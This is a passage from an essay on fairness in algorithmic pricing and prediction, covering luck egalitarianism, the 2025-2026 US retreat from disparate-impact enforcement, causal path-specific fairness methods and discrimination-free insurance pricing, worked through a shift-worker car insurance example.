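A luck egalitarian would object, because shift workers did not choose the bad roads that the additional charge covers. Sargeant and Magnusson do not claim that every accurate price is lawful. An insurer that met their condition might still have to justify its formula and consider alternatives. But their measure uses true differences in risk as its baseline, including differences caused by bad luck.

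The condition is also hard to check, because the true probabilities are unknown. In the Finnish case, the tribunal decided for itself that speakers of Finnish and Swedish should not differ in creditworthiness. Accuracy is also not always a defence. Since 2012, EU law has barred insurers from using a customer's sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

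Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, argues that acting on a prediction can be objectionable even when the prediction is accurate, because people have a duty not to compound an earlier injustice. One of her examples is an insurer that charges more to women whose partners have beaten them, because they are more likely to be hurt again. The insurer did not commit the violence, but it would be using the effects of a wrong as its reason for making the victim worse off. Hellman does not think this duty outweighs every other consideration. An insurer might be entitled to charge the higher price if it would otherwise go bankrupt.

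Her argument explains much of what seems unfair in *Griggs*. North Carolina had given Black children worse schools, and Duke Power then refused them better jobs because they lacked diplomas. Her argument would also apply to night driving if minority customers worked nights because employers had refused them day jobs, but not to someone who took night shifts to leave his days free for surfing.

One objection to Hellman's argument is that it leaves out people whose bad luck is nobody's fault. A woman with an inherited illness may have the same risk of injury as a woman with a violent partner, and she did not choose her risk either. A luck egalitarian would ask why only the second has a complaint about her premium. Hellman can answer that becoming involved in a wrong is different from failing to relieve a misfortune. That seems right about the violent partner, but it helps less with poverty,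 because people disagree about whether poverty is an injustice or a misfortune. An insurer would also need to know the history behind each customer's conduct, which its records seldom contain.

### US law in December 2026

Since April 2025, the US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. President Trump announced the policy in Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). He argued that disparate-impact liability presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, even if everyone had an equal opportunity to succeed. In his view, it pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race, stops employers from hiring on merit and violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He objected to pursuing equal results "regardless of individual strengths, effort, or achievement",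 an objection close to the argument from choice.

*Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, replied that the president had misunderstood the law. His description of a "near insurmountable presumption" is hard to reconcile with the legal test. As Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes, an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies its policy. His concern about racial balancing is stronger, because a company that fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to adjust its results than to defend its criteria.

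Trump told all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He withdrew presidential approval from parts of the Justice Department's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes that receive federal money, and the department removed the regulations' disparate-impact provisions in December 2025. He also instructed the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending the equivalent regulations at every other agency, including the Education and Transportation Departments. The Federal Trade Commission and other agencies that enforce lending and housing law had to review their pending cases and existing court settlements. In the same order, he asked for guidance to help people without a college education get jobs, although *Griggs* had helped workers without diplomas.

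The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on arrest and conviction records. The guidance had warned employers that refusing to hire anyone with a record could have an unlawful disparate impact, and encouraged them to consider the offence, the time since it happened and the job. The agency's withdrawal of its 1978 guidelines on employee selection was still pending in December 2026. Those guidelines explain how employers should show that a test is related to the job. They also include the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

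The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, gives the most detailed legal argument for the new policy in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Regulation B is the CFPB's set of rules under that Act, which dates from 1974. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit. The new version, published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July, states that the Act does not provide for one. A lender is still liable if it designs or uses a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement.

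The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The employment and housing statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable", but the Act has none. The CFPB also worried that lenders might take protected traits into account to reduce their liability, or might avoid new methods because they could not tell how those methods would affect each group.

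Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from individuals, and a majority of all comments opposed the change. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, and that a 1976 Senate report expected courts and agencies to look at the effects of lenders' practices. They also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a complex model makes the decision. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the housing statute's section on home loans, which has no phrase about consequences. The CFPB replied that the Court had barely explained that part of its decision, and that a neighbouring section did have such a phrase. The Court has never ruled on whether the credit statute allows disparate-impact claims, and judges no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

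Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first in Washington, D.C., as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The Alliance alleges that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB did not properly assess the costs or answer the comments, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second case, so it is not a neutral source on the rule. No ruling in either case had been reported by early December.

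A president or an agency can stop enforcing a statute but cannot repeal it, so the effect of the changes depends on where the disparate-impact rule in each area came from.

| Area | Federal agencies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Low priority for enforcement; EEOC guidance withdrawn | Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and workers can sue |
| Federally funded programmes | Justice Department provisions removed; others under review | Little, because the Supreme Court reads the statute itself as covering only intentional discrimination |
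| Housing and mortgages | Housing department proposed repealing its regulation in January 2026 | The Supreme Court allowed claims under the statute in 2015 |
| Other consumer credit | CFPB denies that the statute covers disparate impact | Courts may disagree with the CFPB; some state laws allow claims |

Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* describes the 1991 amendment to employment law. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York for their strong credit discrimination laws, and reports that Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. Trump has asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, so these state protections may face challenges too. Car insurance falls mostly under state insurance law, and some states have their own requirements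 for auditing insurers' models.

A developer who follows only the rules that federal agencies now enforce could still lose a private lawsuit over a hiring model or a mortgage score. But many people cannot afford to sue, and someone rejected by an algorithm may never learn that people like her fared worse than others. Without agency investigations, some unlawful practices will probably continue.

### Circumstances outside the legal list

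Even where courts enforce it fully, discrimination law covers only some of the circumstances that concern a luck egalitarian. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a lender that rejects applicants because they use an Android phone, which may be a sign of low income. They think this is unfair but note that UK law allows it, since poverty is not a protected trait. The US credit statute goes slightly further by forbidding lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, but that rule does not help low-paid workers who receive no assistance.

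The law also protects some things that people choose. UK law, for example, protects people who convert to a religion or decide to get married. A luck egalitarian who wanted to defend this would need a reason other than lack of choice, such as freedom of conscience or Anderson's idea of equal standing among citizens.

An insurer may also justify the charge and win an indirect discrimination case if it proves that it could not stay in business without charging shift workers for bad roads, but a luck egalitarian would still want to compensate those workers. If each protected group made up the same share of the insurer's shift workers as of its day workers, a claimant could not establish a particular disadvantage, and the insurer could charge the average shift worker 280 without having to justify any of it.

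## Separating the causal paths from circumstance to outcome

The average shift worker costs the insurer 140 more than the average day worker. To charge shift workers for only part of that difference, the insurer has to know how shift work produces it. Averages cannot show this, because different causes can produce the same difference.

The usual illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female ones. The gap largely vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most people. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) simplifies the case to two departments and compares two possible explanations. In the first, the university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, whatever their sex, but 70% of men apply to science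 and only 50% of women. In the second, it ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Men are 14 percentage points more likely to get in in both cases, but the university considers applicants' sex only in the second.

Department records would be enough to tell these two explanations apart. But *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proved that no test based only on statistical relationships in the data can always show whether a protected trait influences a prediction by an unacceptable route. The analyst also needs assumptions about what causes what.

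### Drawing the diagram

Analysts state these assumptions in a causal diagram, which has an arrow wherever one variable may directly affect another. For the insurer, with shift work $S$, night trips $N$ and expected cost $Y$, the diagram is

$$\begin{array}{ccc} S & \longrightarrow & Y \\ & \searrow & \uparrow \\ & & N \end{array}$$

Night trips are a *mediator*, a variable through which one variable affects another. Each variable with an incoming arrow also has an equation:

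$$N = 4 + 8S + u, \qquad Y = 100 + 10N + 60S.$$

The background variable $u$ stands for everything other than shift work that makes a driver go out more or less at night. It averages zero in both groups.

The missing arrows are the strongest assumptions, because leaving out an arrow rules out an effect, while drawing one only allows for an effect that may turn out to be zero. This diagram has no arrow from $N$ to $S$, so it assumes that nobody gets a night job because they like driving at night. It also assumes that there is no *confounder*, a third variable that affects both shift work and cost.

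A confounder can hide an effect completely. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a computer system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes began the year with low marks and the same share of those whose classes began with high marks, so the marks appear to have no effect. But the school's neighbourhood affects both the marks and the firing decisions. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had low-scoring classes and about 4.4% if they all had high-scoring ones.

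The last two figures describe an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. Mathematically, it replaces the variable's own equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, explains the difference with Olympic sprinters. Only fast runners win gold medals, but putting on a gold medal won't make anyone run faster. The insurance example has no confounder, so moving a day worker to shifts would raise his expected cost by the same 140 that separates the two groups.

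### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $N(s)$ be the number of night trips a driver would make with shift status $s$. The *nested counterfactual* $Y(s, N(s'))$ is what she would cost the insurer if she had status $s$ but made as many night trips as she would have with status $s'$. Its equations give four averages.

| | Night trips of a day worker | Night trips of a shift worker |
|---|---|---|
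| Roads of a day worker | 140 | 220 |
| Roads of a shift worker | 200 | 280 |

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define the effects as differences between such averages. Here they are

$$\text{total} = E[Y(1,N(1))] - E[Y(0,N(0))] = 280 - 140 = 140,$$
$$\text{direct} = E[Y(1,N(0))] - E[Y(0,N(0))] = 200 - 140 = 60,$$
$$\text{indirect} = E[Y(1,N(1))] - E[Y(1,N(0))] = 280 - 200 = 80.$$

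The direct and indirect effects always add up to the total, because the middle average cancels out. When the equations are linear, as they are here, the indirect effect is also the product of the two coefficients along the path. Shift work adds 8 trips and each trip adds 10, so the indirect effect is 80.

Nabi and Shpitser use nicotine patches, which supply a smoker's nicotine without the smoke, to give a practical meaning to hypothetical cases like a shift worker who makes only as many night trips as a day worker. A works bus could do something similar for shift workers. They would make fewer night trips by car, but would still use the worse roads when they drove.

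The split is less clear-cut if the two causes interact. In the version of the example where a night trip costs 10 on good roads and 15 on bad ones, with no fixed charge for the roads, the group averages are still 140 and 280. But a shift worker with a day worker's four trips would cost 160, so the direct effect is 20 and the indirect effect is 120. If the insurer instead starts by giving a day worker twelve trips on good roads, his cost rises by 80, and moving him to bad roads adds another 60. The $40 difference between the two splits comes from making extra trips on worse roads, and nothing about the drivers determines which path it should be assigned to.

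The *path-specific effect* along a path is the change in the outcome when the analyst switches $S$ from 0 to 1 along that path but leaves it at 0 everywhere else.

### Which paths may remain

Nabi and Shpitser proposed that discrimination is an effect of the protected trait along particular causal paths. Many people would accept a fitness test for construction jobs even if it lets sex influence who is hired, but the same test would be unacceptable for accountants. Nabi and Shpitser say that people who know the field must decide which paths are unfair, because this can't be derived mathematically.

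Kilbertus and colleagues ask the designer to label variables instead of paths. A *resolving variable* is one that the trait influences in a way the designer accepts, as many people accept department choice at Berkeley. From what they call the sceptic's viewpoint, every path from the trait to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable except those that pass through a variable the designer has labelled a proxy. Other researchers define proxies differently. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that some call a feature a proxy if it merely correlates with the trait, while others look at whether the model uses it or at what somebody intended.

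Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had her protected trait been different and everything the trait does not cause stayed the same. This definition has no list of acceptable causal paths. If the insurer treats shift work as the trait, it can test in three steps its price for the shift worker who makes 9 night trips.

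1. Work out her background variable from what she did. Shift workers average 12 trips, so $u = 9 - 12 = -3$.
2. Change $S$ from 1 to 0.
3. Run the equations again with the same $u$. She makes $4 - 3 = 1$ night trip and costs 110.

The insurer charges her 250 under the full-cost formula and would charge her 110 if she were a day worker, so the formula is not counterfactually fair. A price based only on $u$ would be counterfactually fair.

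Kusner and colleagues also use a car insurance example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than other people. An insurer that leaves out race and charges extra for red cars would overcharge that group. To remove the influence of race, the insurer has to include it in the calculation. A linear model that uses both race and colour can adjust for the group's taste in cars and isolate aggression.

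A test of group averages can miss unfairness that counterfactual fairness would detect. Kilbertus and colleagues compare the distribution of predictions under different interventions. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that this distribution could stay the same even if every individual's prediction reversed. For example, half of the applicants might get a loan only if they were men, and the other half only if they were women. The approval rates would be equal even though sex decided every case.

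*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the individual test only to selected paths. If the effect of shift work on night driving is unfair, the method subtracts it from each shift worker's record and keeps the rest. Her 9 trips become 1, the direct effect of 60 is also removed, and her price is 110. Since this treats everyone as a day worker, the insurer would collect 70 too little per driver and have to add 70 to each price, making hers 180. Nabi and Shpitser's method instead averages over any variable that carries an unfair effect, so it ignores how often she drives at night.

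The table shows what each choice would mean for her and for the day worker who makes 7 night trips. Every rule collects an average of 210 per driver.

| What the insurer does | Shift worker, 9 trips | Day worker, 7 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both paths | 250 | 170 |
| Removes the direct path and treats night trips as resolving | 220 | 200 |
| Removes both paths but keeps $u$ | 180 | 240 |
| Removes both paths and ignores night trips | 210 | 210 |

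The second rule is Barry's view expressed in causal terms, and the third is Roemer's. Their philosophical disagreement is entirely about the path from $S$ through $N$ to $Y$.

Real data have many more variables, and few designers know enough to draw every causal arrow between them. Plečko and Bareinboim's *standard fairness model* only requires designers to sort the variables into four groups: the trait, the outcome, the mediators, and the confounders, which are associated with the trait but not caused by it. For the COMPAS reoffending score, the trait is race, the mediators are a defendant's juvenile record, earlier offences and current charge, and the confounders are age and sex. In one Florida county, non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get a high-risk label. The method divides that gap into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through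 the mediators, and a *spurious* part that comes from the confounders.

Researchers disagree about whether the spurious part is unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim count it as potentially discriminatory unless business necessity justifies it. Loftus and colleagues would not call a prediction unfair to a racial group just because the group is younger. If using age is wrong, they would add age to the protected traits. A luck egalitarian can accept this, since age is also a circumstance.

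In this literature, calling a causal path a business necessity means allowing it to affect predictions or decisions. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) describes a range of policies between two fairness standards that had seemed incompatible. If no path is necessary, predictions should not differ on average between groups, as with a flat price of 210. If every path is necessary, predictions should follow the real differences in risk, as with prices of 140 and 280. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds an intermediate option for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. If everyone in one group is at 9% and everyone in another is at 11%, the cut-off turns a two-point difference in risk into rejection of the entire second group. *Weak* business necessity allows a path to affect the predicted risk but does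 not allow the cut-off to enlarge the disparity along that path. *Strong* business necessity allows both.

### Paths that data cannot separate

Sometimes an analyst cannot calculate the effect along a path, however much data there is. Suppose the insurer wants to charge for the dangers of darkness but not for those of disturbed sleep. Let $N$ now record whether someone drives mostly by night or by day, and let $T$ record when she sleeps.

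$$\begin{array}{ccccc} S & \longrightarrow & N & \longrightarrow & Y \\ & & & \searrow & \uparrow \\ & & & & T \end{array}$$

To isolate the path that avoids sleep, the insurer needs to know what would happen if a driver drove at the hours that go with shift work but slept as she would if she drove at the hours that go with day work. $N$ has to take both values at once for the same driver. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this problem arises and calls such a variable a *recanting witness*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) summarises the result. If there are no hidden variables, an analyst can calculate the effect along a set of paths if and only if the set has no recanting witness.

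An invented case shows why more data would not help. In each job, half of the drivers drive mostly at night and half by day. Nine in ten sleep at hours that suit their driving, and a driver crashes if and only if her sleeping hours do not suit her driving. Two explanations fit these facts.

- A driver's job has no influence on when she drives. Changing the job then changes nothing, and the effect along the path that avoids sleep is zero.
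- Every driver would do the opposite in the other job. If her driving hours switched and her sleep stayed the same, nine drivers in ten would crash instead of one, so the effect is 80 percentage points.

The records would be exactly the same under either explanation, and so would the results of any experiment that randomly assigned people to jobs, driving hours or sleeping hours. To tell which explanation is right, the insurer would have to see the same driver in both jobs at the same time.

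The insurer can still calculate the combined effect of the two paths through $N$, which is zero under both explanations. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a larger diagram in which two of the four paths pass through the witness. Only those two have effects that the analyst cannot generally calculate separately. An effect along a path that avoids the witness may be calculable under assumptions that *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists. One is that certain variables are independent across different counterfactual worlds, which nobody can observe together.

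Stronger assumptions can remove the problem. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) contrasts the recanting-witness rule, which assumes no particular form for the equations, with the study of coefficients in linear models. If every effect is linear and nothing interacts, the insurer can multiply the coefficients along each path, as it did to get 80. But the figure would then depend on the assumption of linearity, which is false in the sleep example.

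Nabi and Shpitser criticise researchers who use a makeshift correction when they cannot calculate an effect. In fields such as predicting reoffending, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a correction that leaves the discrimination in place. An insurer can take the easier option of treating both paths the same way and giving up charging for darkness alone.

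### The part of a mediator that a person chose

These criteria mostly require the designer to accept or reject a circumstance's whole effect through a mediator. Neither option suits night driving well, because some of a shift worker's trips come from her job and some from her own plans. Department choice at Berkeley has the same problem. Loftus and colleagues say that applicants had some control over where they applied, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the lack of role models. In their view, calling the path through department choice fair assumes that applicants chose freely, an assumption they call "a judgement call".

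The insurer could try to divide the mediator itself. The equation for night trips already has two parts:

$$N = \underbrace{4 + 8S}_{\text{average for the type}} + \underbrace{u}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The *residual* is the number of night trips a driver makes minus the average for people in her circumstances. With several measured circumstances $C$, it is $u = N - E[N \mid C]$, where $N$ is her number of night trips. If the insurer treats the average as circumstance and the residual as choice, it can charge for $u$ alone. If shift workers average 12 night trips, it would then charge a shift worker who makes 15 for only 3 of them.

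Plečko and Bareinboim read their Berkeley model similarly. They attribute the effect of sex on department choice to social pressure, and say that the background variable represents the applicant's "natural inclination" towards science. Counterfactual fairness also uses background variables, but Kusner and colleagues don't claim that people chose these variables, and require only that the trait did not cause them. The luck egalitarian has to add the claim about choice, and with it the assumption behind Roemer's ranks that whatever the measured circumstances do not explain is the person's own doing.

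The mathematics doesn't support that assumption. Suppose a warehouse holds a monthly lottery to decide who covers the extra night shifts, and the losers make several more trips than the winners. Across the workforce, $u$ averages zero and is unrelated to whether someone is a shift worker, as the equations require, but nobody chose how many extra trips to make. The subtraction shows only that $u$ is unrelated to the listed circumstances, which can be true of luck as well as choice.

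The residual can also leave out things that people did choose. If shift workers often go out together after work because they enjoy it, those trips raise the average for shift workers, so nobody pays for them. Roemer would accept this, but Barry would say that the insurer has excused people from paying for trips they chose to make.

The insurer must also choose whether to express the residual as the driver's trips minus the average for her type or as her rank within that type. In the running example, both methods give the same answer because the two groups are equally spread out. If the standard deviation were 6 trips among shift workers and still 3 among day workers, a shift worker with 18 trips and a day worker with 7 would both be one standard deviation above average, so they would have the same rank. But if the insurer subtracted the average, it would hold the shift worker responsible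 for 6 trips and the day worker for 3.

Subtraction implies that she would have made 10 night trips in a day job, and rank implies 7. Loftus and colleagues show that data alone cannot be used to choose between such accounts, because different equations can fit the same records, and even the same experimental results, while implying different counterfactuals for individuals. The insurer therefore has to defend its choice on moral grounds. It should use subtraction if it believes drivers should pay for the extra risk they create, and rank if it believes they should pay for being less careful than their peers.

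The residual matters less when the mediator is measured in more detail. If the insurer could record trips to work separately from other night trips, it could allow the path through leisure trips and forbid the path through commuting. The nurse's drive to the ward would no longer count as her choice just because her colleagues happened to work fewer nights that month. Some leisure trips would still result from luck, such as a parent's sudden illness, but the insurer would have to guess about fewer trips.

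### Whether race and sex can be causes

A critic might accept the analysis of shift work and still object to a causal diagram that begins with race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such diagrams misrepresent what these categories are. They dispute *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal link and leave the rest as they were. The direct effect of sex on admission depends on this assumption, because calculating it means changing an applicant's sex while holding her department fixed.

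The first example is religion. Mass, papal authority and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass would mistake part of the category for its effect. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, a modular diagram would still treat "Catholic" as the same thing with the same other effects. The point is about the category, so it holds even if individual Catholics skip Mass or disagree with the Pope.

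Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works similarly. Part of being a woman in a society like ours is being expected to study some subjects and not others, so an analyst who treats department choice as a separate effect of sex leaves out part of what sex means socially. They compare this with an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. She is irrational and perhaps unkind, but her rejections aren't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no different. They conclude that the usual distinction between direct and indirect effects has little moral or metaphysical basis, and that analysts should first map the social facts that make up the category.

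Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, had already answered a related objection to modularity. He held that an intervention can be well defined even if no one could carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that their objection is not about practical difficulty. If a chemist removes a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what remains is no longer water, and it would be a mistake to expect it to behave like water.

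Kilbertus and colleagues, writing before this critique, intervene on proxies such as a person's name rather than on race or sex themselves. Researchers have done this in practice by sending employers identical CVs under different names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe that people usually misread these studies too, because a name matters to an employer only through what it signals about a social group. They may be right about the interpretation, but the difference in how employers treat otherwise identical applications is still good evidence of discrimination at that stage. The experiment cannot divide what happened to the applicant beforehand into separate causal paths.

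Loftus and colleagues had earlier suggested that a counterfactual about race can compare two hypothetical people who have the same background variables but different races. This avoids the oddity of imagining one person with another race, but it does not answer the main objection. Someone still has to say which facts about a person are background and which belong to her race, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

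The objection has less force against the insurer's own diagram, because an employer can move a driver from nights to days and she remains the same person with the same friends and the same car. But for somebody with no bus, driving to work at night is close to being part of what night-shift work is, while driving to a party is not, which is another reason to record the two kinds of trip separately. The objection would apply in full if a court asked the insurer to trace its prices back to ethnicity, because being steered into night work may be part of what it means to belong to that minority. The insurer could still separate the cost of the roads from the cost of the trips, but it would have much weaker grounds for separating a customer's ethnicity from her job.

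## Training a predictor to leave circumstance out

Once the insurer has decided which causal paths may affect its prices, it needs to train a model that keeps those paths and drops the rest. Deleting the column that records who works shifts is not enough here, because shift work and night driving are closely related, so deleting the column changes what drivers pay for each night trip.

### Deleting the column

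An insurer trains a *blind model* by leaving the circumstance out of the inputs. Suppose the car insurer fits a straight line to its customers' costs using only their night trips, $N$. The true expected cost is $100 + 10N + 60S$, where $S$ is 1 for a shift worker and 0 for a day worker. Drivers who make many night trips are mostly shift workers, so the best-fitting line's predicted cost per trip includes part of the cost of bad roads.

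The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the distortion. The slope on $N$ changes by the effect of the missing variable, multiplied by how fast that variable rises with $N$:

$$b_{\text{blind}} = 10 + 60 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(N)}.$$

Half of the drivers are shift workers, so the variance of $S$ is 1/4. Shift workers average 8 more trips, so the covariance of $S$ and $N$ is $8 \times 1/4 = 2$. The variance of $N$ is 25, with 9 from within the groups and 16 from between them. The slope is therefore $10 + 60 \times 2/25 = 14.8$.

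The line passes through the average driver, who makes 8 trips and costs 210, so the price for $N$ trips is $91.6 + 14.8N$. The average day worker pays 150.8 and the average shift worker pays 269.2. Shift work is not an input to the model, yet the average shift worker still pays 38.4 of the 60 that bad roads add to her cost. A day worker who goes out one more night pays an extra 14.8 for a trip that costs the insurer 10. He pays the difference because the trip makes him look more like a shift worker.

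A more flexible model makes this distortion worse. If trips follow a bell curve in each group, a blind model that can fit any curve would charge people at the two group averages about 148 and 272, closer to the full costs of 140 and 280. The distortion can also be much larger. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chance of having the protected trait rises steadily from 0 to 1 along with a legitimate feature. The feature's true slope is 1, but the blind model estimates it as 2.

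The blind price is hard to justify on any moral view. Those who want people to pay for their whole risk would prefer the full cost, and those who think shift workers shouldn't pay for the roads would object that the blind price still charges them for most of the difference.

### Training with the circumstance and then averaging over it

The remedy is to include the circumstance in the training data and then prevent the model from using it to tell customers apart. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed such a method, which removes proxy effects and predicts better than a model that excludes every contentious variable. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presented essentially the same procedure and justified it mathematically. For the car insurer, the procedure has three steps.

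1. Fit a model that uses both night trips and shift work. With enough data, this recovers $100 + 10N + 60S$.
2. For each customer, compute the price she would pay as a day worker, $100 + 10N$, and as a shift worker, $160 + 10N$, leaving her night trips as they are.
3. Charge everyone the average of the two, weighted by the share of each group among all customers. Here that is $130 + 10N$.

In general, if $\mu(x,d)$ is the expected cost of someone with legitimate features $x$ and trait $d$, the two prices are

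$$\text{blind: } \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x), \qquad \text{averaged: } \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d).$$

The blind price weights each possible circumstance by how likely it is for a person with these features, which amounts to guessing her circumstance. The averaged price avoids this guess by using the same weights for everybody.

The average day worker now pays 170 and the average shift worker 250. Each night trip again adds 10 to the price, and all customers share the cost of the roads equally. On Barry's view, the insurer should charge these prices if it counts the roads as circumstance.

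Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented health insurance data. In their example, women claim more often than men, and women make up 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. The table shows claims per person insured.

| | Women | Men | Blind | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The blind model overstates the danger of smoking because it attributes part of the difference between women and men to cigarettes. Women cause 53.6% of the costs in this example but would pay 47.8% under the blind price and 45.7% under the averaged one. Lindholm and colleagues point out that the formula does not take past injustice into account. If the labels for men and women were swapped, men would gain instead.

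Their averaged prices bring in 110.77 when the claims come to 112, so the insurer would lose money. They fix this by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%. The car insurer has no shortfall as long as the cost of the roads is a fixed 60. But in the version where each night trip costs 10 on good roads and 15 on bad ones, the averaged price is $100 + 12.5N$, which brings in 200 per driver when the average cost is 210. The insurer could add 10 to every price, so that the average day worker pays 160 and the average shift worker pays 260. Or it could give the shift workers' price a weight of three-quarters, so that they pay 155 and 265. The formula allows either, but shift workers cover more of the shortfall under the second.

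The method also requires an estimate of what each kind of customer would cost under each circumstance. Lindholm and colleagues consider a model that uses the type of college a person attended, including girls' colleges. No man has attended a girls' college, so there is no data on what such a man would cost. The insurer must either drop the feature or assume that sex makes the same difference to cost whatever college someone attended, which it can't check. A column recording who has a night-shift parking permit would cause the same problem for the car insurer.

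Later papers have built on this formula. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) offers a way to handle several protected traits at once. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) says the formula removes a trait's direct and indirect causal effects. This is misleading, because the effect that runs through night trips remains, so the average shift worker still pays 80 more than the average day worker. The formula removes only the direct effect of the roads and the model's guess about who drives on them.

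### Measuring each driver against her own group

An insurer that agrees with Roemer has to remove that 80 as well. It can do so by adjusting each driver's price only for the residual, the difference between her $N$ and the average for her type, $\mu_S$. The price becomes $210 + 10(N - \mu_S)$, so the average driver of each type pays 210.

The table compares the methods. The added squared error is the average squared difference between each price and the driver's full expected cost. It excludes the error that no insurer can avoid, which is due to luck in who crashes.

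| Price | Average day worker | Average shift worker | Added squared error | View it puts into practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 140 | 280 | 0 | People pay for their whole risk |
| Blind | 150.8 | 269.2 | 324 | None |
| Averaged over shift work | 170 | 250 | 900 | Barry |
| Distance from the type's average | 210 | 210 | 4,900 | Roemer |
| Same for all | 210 | 210 | 5,800 | Nobody is responsible for anything |

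Averaging overcharges every day worker by 30 and undercharges every shift worker by 30, so its mean squared error is $30^2 = 900$. For the distance price, both amounts are 70, so its mean squared error is $70^2 = 4{,}900$. The blind model's error varies with the number of trips. Its mean square is $60^2$ times the variance of $S$ not explained by night trips, or $3{,}600 \times (0.25 - 0.16) = 324$.

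An engineer testing accuracy might hardly notice these errors. Suppose the average driver has a one-in-twenty chance of a claim for 4,200 dollars. Luck alone produces a squared error of about 840,000, and the distance price adds less than 1% to it. Customers would notice much sooner. If each would pay at most 25% more than their own expected cost, a day worker with $N$ night trips would pay up to $125 + 12.5N$ dollars. Almost all day workers would accept the blind price. Under the averaged price, those who make fewer than two night trips would cancel, which is about a quarter of them if trips follow a bell curve. The insurer would then lose about 4 dollars on each remaining driver, and raising prices to cover this would make more drivers cancel. Under the distance price, only day workers with at least 18 night trips would stay, so practically all of them would leave. The insurer would then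 collect an average of 210 dollars from people who cost it 280.

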